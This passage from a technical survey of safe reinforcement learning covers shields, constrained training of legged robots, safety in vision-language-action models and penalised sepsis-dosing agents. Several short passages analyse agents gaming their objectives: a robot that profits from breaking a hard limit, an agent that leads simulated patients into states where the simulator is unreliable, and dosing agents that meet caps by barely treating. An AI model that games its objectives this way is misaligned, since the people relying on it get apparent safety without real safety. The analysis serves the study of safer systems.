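Now suppose that the shield is designed for a dry road but the road is wet. It starts to brake 32.5 metres from the lorry, which would leave room to spare on a dry road. The car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes respond, then slows at only 4 m/s² over the remaining 25 metres and hits the lorry at 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. The shield did exactly what its designers had proved it would do, but their proof assumed a dry road.

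Designers must decide separately what a shield should do once its model has failed. If water enters the tank faster than the 2 litres a second that Alshiekh and colleagues assumed, the observed water level will eventually contradict the model, and their shield will permit every action from then on. This is consistent with their proof, which covers only environments that fit the model, but an engineer would probably prefer an alarm and a cautious fallback.

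Delayed sensor data can also make the model wrong. At 15 m/s, a car whose data arrives 0.2 seconds late is already 3 metres closer to the lorry than the shield calculates. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that allow for delayed observations and tests them in the CARLA driving simulator. It also covers shields for automated valet parking that use probabilities instead of certainties. The thesis describes its work as the first to use shielding to avoid collisions in realistic driving simulators. Whether that is right depends on how narrowly one defines shielding, because the survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists earlier driving studies that replaced or projected unsafe actions in detailed simulators. Few of the surveyed studies involved physical machines, although one tested projection on a small racing car.

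When hard limits on the environment are unavailable, a shield can allow actions whose estimated risk is low enough. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a software tool that turns such a shield into a mask. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery area without sliding into lava. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it learned quickly with only a few violations. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In another test, the shield allowed no risk and assumed the worst about a pursuing adversary. The shielded agent learned to reach its goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to escape.

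Developers who have no model to write down can train the shield instead, but this brings back some of the problems of penalties. *FAITH* (2026) presents a learned shield for systems with many variables. It came close to matching a shield derived from equations, but cutting the maximum penalty in its training to a quarter of its original value made the system less safe. Users of a learned shield have to test how often it is wrong, because the induction argument holds only if the shield never allows an unsafe action.

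### When no action is safe

When every action fails the check, a mask sets all the probabilities to zero, and rescaling them would mean dividing by zero. If this happens because two rules conflict, as in the paracetamol example, the developer can avoid it by applying the lower-ranked rule only where the higher one leaves a choice. For a car that can no longer stop in time, the developer has to specify a last resort, such as braking as hard as possible.

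Other people can also force a car into such a state. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car that needs 26.25 metres to stop, braking will not prevent a collision. To be sure of stopping for someone who steps out 5 metres ahead, the car in the example would have to stay below about 19 km/h wherever a person could be hidden from view. A shield that covered every such possibility would make city driving very slow.

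Krasowski and colleagues note that developers therefore often weaken the guarantee to *legal* or *passive* safety, under which unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count as violations. A legally safe car obeys the traffic rules and so does not cause a collision. A passively safe car is at rest whenever a collision occurs.

Passive safety is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it is a weaker guarantee than "never hit anyone". Like the nuPlan exception for stationary cars, it does not count a collision against a car that pulls out in front of another vehicle and stops. An expert who is told that a shield is "provably safe" should ask which collisions the proof leaves out. She could then add a rule against pulling out with too little room, but to enforce it the shield would need to predict what the other driver can do.

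### How an agent comes to depend on its shield

As the dosing example showed, an agent that keeps the full reward for its shield's substitute actions may never learn to be safe without the shield. A car trained this way has a perfect safety record while its shield works, but if the shield's sensor fails, nothing else will stop the car.

Adding the shield only after training causes a different problem, because the agent hasn't learned to work with it. For example, the agent tries to speed up, the shield brakes, and the agent tries to speed up again as soon as there is room. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this kind of conflict made the system jerk back and forth. *FAITH* reports an experiment in which an agent trained without the shield earned less reward because it had not adapted to the shield's corrections. The agent was also slightly less safe, possibly because it proposed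 many unsafe actions, which made it harder to train a good shield.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same shield during training and deployment for robots that compete against each other. The shield searches for the safe action closest to the one the robot requested and switches to a learned fallback if it doesn't find one. Because the shield is on throughout training, the robots learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that seldom trigger it. This helps while the shield is on, but the robots may not choose safe actions without it.

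The penalty for triggering the shield reduces this dependence but may not remove it, so the developer should record both the action the agent chose and the action carried out at each step. Two cars with no collisions can depend on their shields to very different degrees if one triggers its shield every few minutes and the other once a month. A sudden rise in interventions may also be the first sign that traffic has changed or a sensor is drifting. Before relying on either car, the developer can switch off its shield in a simulator and count the collisions the shield had been preventing.

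## Legged robots: penalties, constraints and early termination compared

Developers usually train walking robots in a simulator and then run the policy on a real machine, where they can measure how often it breaks the limits used in training. Most of these limits protect the hardware. For Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) sets limits of 3 newton-metres (N·m) on each motor's torque, 16 radians per second on each joint's speed and 50 newtons on the force on each foot. It also prohibits collisions of the knees and the trunk.

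A simple action mask can't enforce a torque limit the way it can a dose limit, because the policy doesn't choose torques. It chooses a target angle for each joint fifty times a second, and a separate controller pushes the joint towards that angle with a torque that grows with the gap. On Solo-12, a gap of 0.75 radians (43 degrees) produces 4 × 0.75 = 3 N·m, leaving aside a damping term. If a foot catches on a step, the gap can grow and take the torque over the limit. The controller could cap the torque, but a robot halfway up a step might then fall, so developers want a policy that rarely needs more torque than the limit allows.

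### The usual list of penalties

Most developers turn each limit into a penalty. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot loses 100 points for each joint past its position limit and 10 for each joint past its speed limit. It earns at most 5 points for following the speed command and 5 for following the turning command, so one joint moving too fast cancels both rewards. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) uses a fixed penalty of 8 points when the body, head, hip or thigh touches the ground or an obstacle.

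Choosing the weights is slow. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) cites reward functions with up to 16 terms and 11 different weights, where changing one setting may take four more training runs. But a well-chosen penalty can work. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a simulated 60 kg robot to walk without tilting more than about 10 degrees. With the best fixed weight from a grid search, the robot exceeded that limit three times in 25,000 time steps.

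One method adjusts the weights on the task reward and the penalty as the robot moves. If the only limit is on tilt, the task reward's weight is 1 − (tilt/limit)², so it falls to 75% at half the permitted tilt and to zero at the limit, while the penalty's weight rises to match. A real four-legged robot trained this way learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) recorded how they tuned a simulated robot that could run but hit things with its body, let its feet slide and didn't trot. Using penalties, they needed nine training runs. For body contact, weights of 1 and 100 were too small and 10,000 worked. For sliding feet, 100 was too small, 10,000 made the robot run worse, and 1,000 was about right. Adding a penalty for the wrong gait then made the feet slide more again.

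Training with constraints took three runs, one for each limit. The gait limit increased sliding here too, from 0.05 to 0.09 metres per second, still below the limit of 0.1. The search for penalty weights changed them by large factors, so a more careful search might have been shorter or longer. Both approaches produced similar behaviour, and the constraints mainly saved the engineers' time.

### Eleven constraints and one weight to tune

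For their main experiments, Kim and colleagues used 11 constraints. Six limit how often something happens:

- a joint leaves its permitted range of angles, speeds or torques (three constraints);
- a part other than the feet touches something;
- the body is too low or tilts too far;
- the feet depart from the intended gait.

The other five constraints limit averages, such as how fast the feet slide on average. The reward kept only three terms, for following commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. For each new robot, the researchers retuned only the weight on torque. They also adapted some of the limits to the robot's size and shape, but limits are easier to set than weights because they have physical units. The program could read the speed and torque limits from the robot's description file.

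They trained the robot with a version of IPO, whose penalty grows as a cost nears its limit. This penalty is undefined above the limit, where an untrained robot usually starts, so the program temporarily sets each limit just above the current cost and lowers it as the robot improves.

Constrained training kept all seven simulated robots within every limit. The robots weighed from 11 to 135 kg; six had four legs and one had two. For comparison, a reward with 12 terms and no constraints was tuned for a robot called Raibo, then used unchanged on ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. With that reward, ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions, whereas the constrained version transferred well. Raibo itself tracked commands more accurately with the 12-term reward, but the difference almost disappeared when the constrained version used the same type of tracking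 reward.

They then tested two real robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, on stairs, slippery hills, loose planks and leaves that hid obstacles. Raibo also climbed a slope of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second. They recorded how often Raibo's joints left their permitted ranges during about 25 minutes outdoors. Their figures are averages over 12 joints, so they don't show how often at least one joint was out of range, which depends on whether the joints broke their limits at the same time.

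| Limit | Average per joint | At least one joint, if all broke it together | At least one joint, if never two at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.7% | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| Speed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Torque | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Maximum allowed for each | 2.5% | 2.5% | 30% |

Raibo was well within all three budgets. But a budget of 2.5% would let a single knee motor exceed its torque limit 30% of the time, provided the other joints never did. An engineer worried about that motor should set a separate limit for it. Kim and colleagues avoided a budget of zero because it is hard to meet.

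### Cutting off future reward

CaRL, the driving agent described earlier, loses all its future reward when it has a collision. Chane-Sane and colleagues use a milder version of this idea, called Constraints as Terminations (CaT). Each violation has a termination probability δ, and training multiplies all reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps walking, so it can still learn how to recover. For each constraint,

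δ = p_max × (excess over the limit / largest recent excess),

where the fraction can't exceed 1. If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts.

Suppose p_max is 0.25, a knee applies 3.5 N·m against a limit of 3 N·m, and the largest recent excess was 2 N·m. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625, so the robot loses 6.25% of its reward from then on. If the same excess lasts ten steps, or a fifth of a second, the robot keeps 0.9375¹⁰, or 52%, of the reward that follows.

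Unlike a limit on average violations, this method doesn't let the robot offset a violation with good behaviour elsewhere in the episode. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) cites this as an advantage for spacecraft, where a single hard impact matters. However, the robot still gains from a violation that adds more future reward than δ takes away.

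Chane-Sane and colleagues call a constraint hard if its p_max is 1. They treat the limits on collisions and foot forces as hard, and raise p_max for the other limits, including torque, from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. But under their formula, violating even a hard constraint removes all future reward only when the excess is as large as the worst recent one. If a foot hits the ground with 5 newtons too much force and the worst recent excess was 50, the robot loses 10% of its future reward. As large violations become rarer, the same 5-newton excess removes a larger share.

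### Limits that are too strict at the start

The researchers compared four methods on a simulated Solo-12 walking on flat ground, with four training runs for each.

| Method | Total reward | Time with any joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | – |
| CaT with every limit hard from the start | 0 | – |
| N-P3O (a penalty on costs over budget) | 593 | 8% |
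| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The robot learned nothing under the two strictest methods. It had more than 60 limits, and the researchers suggest that an untrained robot always breaks at least one. It then receives no reward whatever it does, so training can't steer it towards better movements. N-P3O was the researchers' own reproduction of an earlier method, so the original developers might have got better results from it.

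Strict limits can work if the developer introduces them gradually. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) describes robots that shut down if they draw too much current and can break if they land too fast. Violating a limit ends all future reward, but most of these limits apply only after the robot has learned the basic movement.

### Torque on the real robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested Solo-12 on a slope, a platform about as high as the robot's body, and real stairs, which it approached from the front and from the side. Each version made 40 attempts at each obstacle.

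| Version | Successful attempts | Time over the torque limit | Time over the limit on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for following commands | 79.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Following commands as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| As the first row, with posture rules always on | 34.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% |

The robot trained with a reward for following commands often would not take the stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of those attempts. When following commands was a constraint instead, the success rate rose to 85%, but the robot spent more than three times as long over the torque limit across all obstacles. The task constraint competes with the safety limits, and the robot seems to have violated the torque limit more in order to complete the task.

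One posture rule requires a level trunk, which is sensible on flat ground but makes climbing onto a platform very hard. The first two versions switch the posture rules off on rough terrain. Leaving them on reduced success and increased violations of the separate torque rule.

These hardware tests compare only versions of CaT, not N-P3O or a tuned penalty. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty with a constraint on real hardware. Their small humanoid robot, BRUCE, used less than half as much energy when a Lagrange multiplier enforced a limit on energy use as when the reward included energy penalties. But they tuned the limit too, adjusting it step by step. Energy use is also a total that can average out over time, so the result is weak evidence about limits that must hold at every moment.

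### When a violation makes other penalties cheaper

Developers who use CaT often keep some ordinary penalties in the reward, such as a penalty on power use. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out that this creates a loophole, because termination reduces future penalties as well as future rewards.

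Suppose a robot that is still learning earns 0.2 points per step for its task and loses 0.5 for power, a net reward of −0.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing like this forever gives a return of −30. Breaking a limit once raises that return to −22.5 if δ = 0.25 and to zero if δ = 1, so the robot does best by breaking a hard limit as soon as possible.

A robot with a positive return has no such reason to break a limit, but the power penalty still gets weaker during a violation. A movement that raises the penalty from 0.2 to 0.8 normally lowers the reward by 0.6, but only by 0.3 while δ is 0.5. High power tends to go with high torque and speed, so the penalty is weakest when the robot is most likely to be straining its motors.

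The researchers fix this by making every reward term non-negative. The penalty for using power becomes a bonus of exp(−power/μ), where μ is 450 watts for the legs. The bonus is 1 at zero power, about 0.5 at 310 watts, and approaches zero as power rises. At 310 watts, the robot in the example now earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 points per step, or 70 in the long run. A violation with δ = 0.25 lowers this to 52.5, so breaking a limit can no longer raise the return by itself.

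Chane-Sane and colleagues assumed non-negative rewards when they derived the method, and the loophole appears when developers ignore that assumption. The repair doesn't restore the full incentive to save power during a violation, because δ also reduces the bonus. It also rewards a robot for standing still. With the published weights, the bonuses for stability, low power and smooth movement total at most 1.55 points per second, compared with 5 for the task, so the task reward should still dominate. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues didn't train a version with ordinary penalties for comparison, so it is unclear how much harm the loophole does in practice.

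The researchers tested the repaired reward on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, in lunar gravity. The robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 ten-second episodes, about 14 hours of operation on easy terrain. Its knees exceeded their torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.9% when the researchers removed all the soft limits. But it exceeded its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.6% of the time. Some targets were 2.5 metres away, so the robot had to travel at exactly the speed limit from the first moment to reach them within ten seconds. The researchers accept this as a conflict between the task and the rule. Longer episodes or nearer targets would have avoided it.

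### Robots that follow instructions

Developers now apply constrained training to *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One of the best-known methods is SafeVLA (Zhang and colleagues, 2025). According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA gives each type of safety cost its own budget and deliberately provokes unsafe behaviour so that the model can learn from it.

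In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) reran SafeVLA alongside their own method in simulation. In the table, an attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes the task without any violation. The second number in each cell is the average safety cost per episode.

| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a place indoors | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.8 | 68% / 1.4 |
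| Fetch an object | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 9.0 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Reach past an obstacle with an arm | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

SafeVLA greatly reduced the safety cost, especially for navigation, but 41% of navigation attempts still failed or included a violation. The table doesn't separate failures from violations. SafeVLA's safety cost also rose when the researchers changed the colours in the simulated rooms, from 1.8 to 3.4 for navigation and from 9.0 to 15.1 for fetching.

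During training, ShieldVLA uses a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. Where it can, training considers only the task reward, and elsewhere only safety. Despite its name, ShieldVLA doesn't use a shield after training. When Tayal and Nambi used the same estimate as a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, a small wheeled robot succeeded in 33% of attempts instead of 54%, and its safety cost was slightly higher. However, they developed ShieldVLA themselves and ran this comparison on only one task.

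*SafeDojo* (2026) runs constrained training inside a learned video model that predicts what the robot's camera would see, so training mistakes happen in predicted scenes. *VLSA* (2025) criticises methods such as SafeVLA for treating safety as a soft objective, and instead adds a safety layer that operates while the robot is running.

### What is left of a hard limit on hardware

Real four-legged robots that were meant never to exceed a torque limit still did so, but rarely and briefly. Solo-12's safest version was over its limit for 0.5% of the time, or 3 seconds in ten minutes. Raibo had at least one joint over its torque limit for between 0.2% and 2.4% of the time. Neither figure measures how far the torque went over the limit, and a motor may tolerate a slight excess for a tenth of a second but not a large one.

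Developers can allow for this by training with a limit below the one that causes damage. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set their torque and speed limits below what the motors can physically do, partly to avoid wear and overheating. If a motor can safely apply 3.5 N·m, training with a limit of 3 N·m makes most small violations harmless. The developer should then count violations of both limits on the real robot, since only torques above 3.5 N·m threaten the motor.

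A margin doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay below the actual limit, so a limit that must never be broken still needs separate protection while the robot is running. On the bicycle robots, the hardware shuts itself down if the electric current gets too high, whatever the policy does. This protects the electronics, but a robot that loses power halfway through a flip will probably crash, so it still needs a policy that rarely triggers the shutdown.

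## A complete case: clinicians' rules for sepsis dosing

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. To keep blood flowing to the organs, doctors give vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure) and fluid through a drip. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, too much can also damage them, and experts do not agree on the right doses. Doctors therefore have no fixed limit to start from, whereas the torque limit of a robot's motor follows from how the motor is built.

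In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues wrote four safety rules for an agent that recommends these doses. They turned the rules into a reward penalty, retrained the agent and counted how often it still broke them. To their knowledge, nobody had done this successfully for several clinical hazards before.

The agent was the AI Clinician, which several of the same researchers had published in 2018. It chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records that show which treatments doctors gave and which patients survived. This is *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent cannot test doses on patients during training. The researchers describe the 2018 version as a proof of concept that was not ready for real patients.

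### Four hazardous decisions

Each rule describes a decision that gives too little or too much of one or both treatments. Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, normally about 70 to 100 mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The records contained 984,269 decision points.

| Hazard | The decision | When it is hazardous | Decision points in that condition | Clinicians made the decision |
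|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Excess vasopressor | More than 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Withheld fluid | No fluid | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Excess fluid | More than 240 mL an hour | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

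Clinicians left dangerously low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time, so either intensive care is worse than most people think or the rule is incomplete.

The experts had caveats about the rule. They found no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, and some patients need a high pressure, for example after a brain injury or a bleed around the brain that has narrowed its arteries. Central venous pressure is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient needs, but the records contained nothing better. To allow for the uncertain thresholds, Festor and colleagues compared the original AI Clinician with the doctors again over a range of blood pressure limits. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in every category except withheld fluid, where the difference was not statistically significant.

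They also trained a model to predict when clinicians would make each hazardous decision. Untreated low blood pressure was more common in patients with milder organ failure and lower lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors may have knowingly tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The records also probably included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude them. Like the recorded drivers' breaches of the safe-distance rule, the 54% therefore includes both mistakes and reasonable decisions, which the rule does not distinguish.

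### Thirty points

The original reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward at every recorded decision that matched one of the four hazards, then retrained the agent. They found 30 by trial and error and describe it as necessary and sufficient to change the policy.

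That is a much weaker standard than requiring an exact penalty, because a policy changes as soon as the agent recommends a different dose for one kind of patient.

The penalty also determines how large a survival benefit justifies a hazardous decision. Suppose that survival earns 100 points and death loses 100, which would fit the paper's estimated values. Survival and death then differ by 200 points, so the 30-point penalty is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. Ignoring discounting, the agent will make a hazardous decision whenever it estimates that this raises the patient's chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. An expert might accept that for a patient with a brain injury. But nobody seems to have asked the experts for this number, and an agent that learns from sparse records can easily overestimate a benefit by 15 percentage points.

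### What the penalty changed

| Who decides | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | – |
| Original agent | 20,079 | 2.0% | 6.6% fewer |
| Penalised agent | 18,929 | 1.9% | 11.9% fewer |

The penalty accounts for less than half of the 12% reduction in hazardous decisions that Festor and colleagues emphasise, which is measured against clinicians. The original agent, trained only on survival, already made 1,410 fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians did. Adding the penalty removed another 1,150, or 5.7% of the original agent's total.

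The clinicians' total may be slightly wrong. Their counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in the table. An arithmetic error seems more likely than overlap between hazards. One decision can match two hazards, but untreated low pressure and withheld fluid can overlap at most 356 times, so at least 644 decisions would have to combine excess vasopressor with excess fluid. If the true total is 22,489, the penalised agent made 16% fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians, but the effect of the penalty itself is still 5.7%.

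The 1.9% rate also understates how often the penalised agent broke a rule when one applied, because no rule applied at most decision points. At least one of the four conditions held at between 147,958 and 158,028 decision points, depending on how much the conditions overlap. At those points, the agent broke a rule 12% to 13% of the time.

Even that figure makes the agent look safer than it is, because about three quarters of the at-risk decisions concern high blood pressure, where clinicians rarely gave the maximum dose anyway. The paper reports that the original agent had a lower rate of each of the four hazards than clinicians did, and that the penalised agent's rates were lower still. So at most 2,986 of the penalised agent's hazardous decisions were excess vasopressor and at most 3,517 were excess fluid. Even if it withheld fluid in all 661 cases where that was hazardous, at least 11,765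 of its hazardous decisions left low pressure untreated. The agent trained to avoid this hazard therefore still recommended almost no treatment for at least 40% of the dangerously low readings.

These counts come from the records on which the agent trained, so its rate for new patients could be higher.

### Did safety come cheap?

Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the agent safer without substantially harming its performance, with little of the usual trade-off between the two. Their evidence is an off-policy evaluation, which uses the doctors' records to estimate how well another policy would have done. The estimated value was 99.5 for the original agent, 90 for the penalised agent and 0 for the clinicians.

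The values of 99.5 and 90 are not comparable, because the first includes only the reward for survival, while the second also includes the penalties. The drop of 9.5 points could mean that more patients would die, that the agent still incurs penalties, or both.

A rough calculation suggests that the penalised agent may do as well on survival as the original one. If each patient has 18 decisions, as in the three-day noradrenaline example, and 1.9% of them are hazardous, the agent makes about 0.35 hazardous decisions per patient. It loses 30 points for each, or about 10 points per patient, which is slightly more than the whole gap. To check this, the researchers would have to score both policies with the original survival reward and report the hazardous decisions separately. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on the reward and that adding penalties should lower it.

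The comparison with clinicians has the same problem in a milder form. The penalised agent scored 90 even after penalties for its hazards, while the clinicians scored 0 without penalties, so the difference in rewards cannot explain the agent's lead. But if survival is worth 100 points, a value of 99.5 would mean that nearly every intensive-care patient with sepsis survives, which is not believable. The estimates are probably too optimistic to show how patients would fare under either agent.

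The authors are probably right that this penalty did little harm, but it also prevented only about one hazardous decision in 17. A change that small has few opportunities to make things worse. Nobody tested how much harm it would do to obey all four rules all the time.

Some of the improvement may also be smaller than it seems, because any dose of vasopressor above zero satisfies the rule against leaving low blood pressure untreated. A patient with a pressure of 45 who gets the smallest available dose no longer counts as untreated, whether or not the pressure recovers. The penalised agent recommended low doses more often, and Festor and colleagues suggest that it may have been correcting untreated low pressure. There is no evidence that the agent exploited the rule, but the violation count could not be used to detect this.

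### Why so many violations remained

The paper doesn't explain why the agent kept making hazardous decisions, so the reasons given here are inferences. The obvious one is that the penalty may have been too small. The researchers stopped at a value that changed the policy, and a larger one might have changed it more.

Another possible reason is that the agent could not tell which patients the rule applied to. Agents of this type often group patients with similar readings and choose one dose for the whole group. This averages the penalty over the group, as happened with the paracetamol patients who looked alike. If one patient in ten has a blood pressure below 55, the 30-point penalty averages only 3 points.

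The records may also have made some of the hazardous choices look beneficial. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated were often less sick, so many of them would have survived whatever the doctor did. An agent that cannot fully account for how sick they were will learn that withholding treatment improves survival, and the penalty then has to be large enough to outweigh this false benefit.

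Clinicians gave fluid at only 305 of the 661 decision points where withholding it was hazardous, so the agent also had few examples of the safer choice to learn from.

None of this would have mattered if the developers had used an action mask, which would have reduced all four hazard counts to zero. All four hazards depend only on the current readings and the chosen dose, so a program can recognise them before the agent acts. The rules also never conflict, because two require some treatment when the pressure is low and the other two limit treatment when it is normal or high. Festor and colleagues describe their safety constraints as limiting the agent's actions, which fits a mask better than a penalty.

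The mask would also apply the rules to patients the experts named as exceptions. For example, the AI Clinician could no longer recommend the maximum vasopressor dose for someone with a brain injury who needs high blood pressure. A doctor could still prescribe that dose, because the system only advises, much as a nurse can dismiss a soft limit on an infusion pump. It would be better to write brain injury into the rule as an exception. If the experts cannot list the exceptions, the rule is not yet ready to be a hard constraint, and using a penalty instead only hides the problem.

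### Learning the rule from clinicians' behaviour

If experts find it hard to write down their exceptions, developers can try to infer the rule from what clinicians do. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, did this with sepsis patients from the same database. They were responding to an earlier agent that recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4% of decisions, compared with 2.3% for physicians. The agent also changed the dose by more than 0.75 between consecutive decisions 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for physicians.

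The first attempt used expert-style rules in a constrained MDP. The agent incurred a cost of 1 for giving more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours, and another 1 for giving more than 1.0 micrograms of vasopressor. The trained agent never broke the vasopressor rule, because it had effectively stopped using the drug. Its highest dose was 0.0011 micrograms, while typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2.

Fang and colleagues blame the rule, because it treats a small excess like a large one and ignores how much each patient can tolerate. Those are weaknesses, but a dose cap of 1.0 gives an agent no reason to avoid a dose of 0.2. The training method seems a more likely cause. Either way, the agent stays under the cap by giving too little of the drug, like the parked car that avoids crashes by not moving.

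Their alternative is to train a network to recognise unsafe treatment by assigning a low cost to sequences of real clinicians' decisions and a high cost to artificial sequences. A second model generates the artificial sequences by aiming for an unrealistically high reward, on the theory that pursuing such a reward will lead it to break safety rules. The network's input includes the patient's history as well as the current readings, so it can in principle learn that a dose is safe for one patient and dangerous for another. The dosing agent then trains with the learned cost.

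This agent also never exceeded 0.75, and its highest dose was 0.11. Fang and colleagues say that it is not overly conservative. That is hard to accept, because it would give a patient in the deepest shock a dose at the bottom of the typical range. (Elsewhere the paper puts the agent's typical distance from clinicians' vasopressor doses at 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. An agent that never exceeds 0.11 could not be that far off, so the two results probably use different scales or versions.)

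The evidence that the learned constraint helps patients is also weak. The researchers took equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, and selected the half whose recorded doses were closest to the agent's recommendations. If the agent's advice had no relation to survival, about 50% of this half would be survivors. The figure was 51.2% for the earlier agent and 60.0% for the new one. But the new model trained without a constraint scored 58.9%, so most of the improvement came from the model. With another training method, a cost function written by GPT-4 scored higher than the learned one, 57.9% to 54.5%.

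The method assumes that clinicians' decisions are already safe and as good as possible, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. In Festor's records, clinicians left dangerously low blood pressure almost untreated 54% of the time, and a constraint learned from such records would probably allow this. The method can recover an unstated rule only if clinicians usually follow it.

Fang and colleagues also define a ventilation task, in which the agent chooses among 49 combinations of oxygen concentration and the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. The agent gets 1 point if the patient survives and loses 1 if the patient dies. Before that, it earns the change in the patient's Apache II score, divided by the score's range. A higher score means a sicker patient, so the printed formula rewards deterioration. Without discounting, the agent earns 1 − 1 = 0 points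 for a patient who goes from the worst score to the best and survives, and −1 + 1 = 0 for one who goes from the best to the worst and dies. Comparing these two imaginary patients exposes the problem, which may be only a misprinted sign. It shows why a medical reward needs the same kind of audit as a driving one.

### Staying close to recorded practice

If no doctor in the records ever gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, an offline agent has no data on what would happen and may overestimate how well the dose would work. A common remedy is conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that don't appear in the records. This in effect encodes a rule to do only what clinicians have done.

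*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that limiting actions is not enough, because a series of ordinary doses can lead to a condition that the records hardly cover. Its method, OGSRL, adds a "guardian" that checks the patient's condition and the dose together. If the combination is rare in the records, the agent incurs a cost, which has its own budget. There are two further costs, one for oxygen saturation below 92% and one for urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. OGSRL trains the agent with constrained policy optimization on records from 18,923 intensive care stays.

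The full method had 49.8% fewer states with low oxygen and 19.6% fewer with low urine output than standard care. An agent with the guardian but no limits on oxygen or urine had 19.0% fewer states with low urine output than standard care, so nearly all the benefit for urine output came from staying close to recorded practice.

The agent that had the limits and no guardian also had fewer unsafe states, but its doses matched the clinicians' only about once in 25,000 decisions, and its fluid doses changed about 76 times as much as theirs from one decision to the next. It met the limits by taking simulated patients into conditions where the simulation was no longer reliable.

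Both kinds of unsafe state still occurred. No dosing policy could guarantee eliminating them, because patients can arrive with low oxygen and the limits apply to expected totals rather than to each moment. The guardian also cannot help with hazards that are common in the records, such as untreated low blood pressure.

Yan and colleagues tested their agents on a model that predicts a patient's next state from similar patients in the records. The full method had an estimated mortality of 1.4%, compared with 6.3% for standard care, but this estimate comes from the same kind of model that its agent had learned to do well in during training.

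They suggest that shields are unsuitable for medicine because nobody can correct treatment in real time. That is reasonable for oxygen saturation but not for a dose limit, because the infusion pumps in Bogotá already enforced one in real time.

### Safety budgets for simulated patients

Simulated patients also let researchers test algorithms that learn by trying treatments. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 770 sepsis patients by combining simplified equations of physiology with a neural network fitted to the patient's record. They did the same for patients with acute low blood pressure, using synthetic records. They warn that the simulators are a benchmark for comparing algorithms, not a validated model of how a treatment would affect a real person.

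The sepsis agent makes 20 decisions per patient over 96 hours. Each decision adds a cost of 1 for every warning sign present: too much vasopressor, lactate of at least 4 mmol/L, or oxygen saturation of at most 88%. During training, a Lagrange multiplier enforces an average cost limit of 0.1 per decision, or two warning signs per patient over the four days.

The table shows how much of the time the simulated patients were in the safe range when decisions were evenly spaced.

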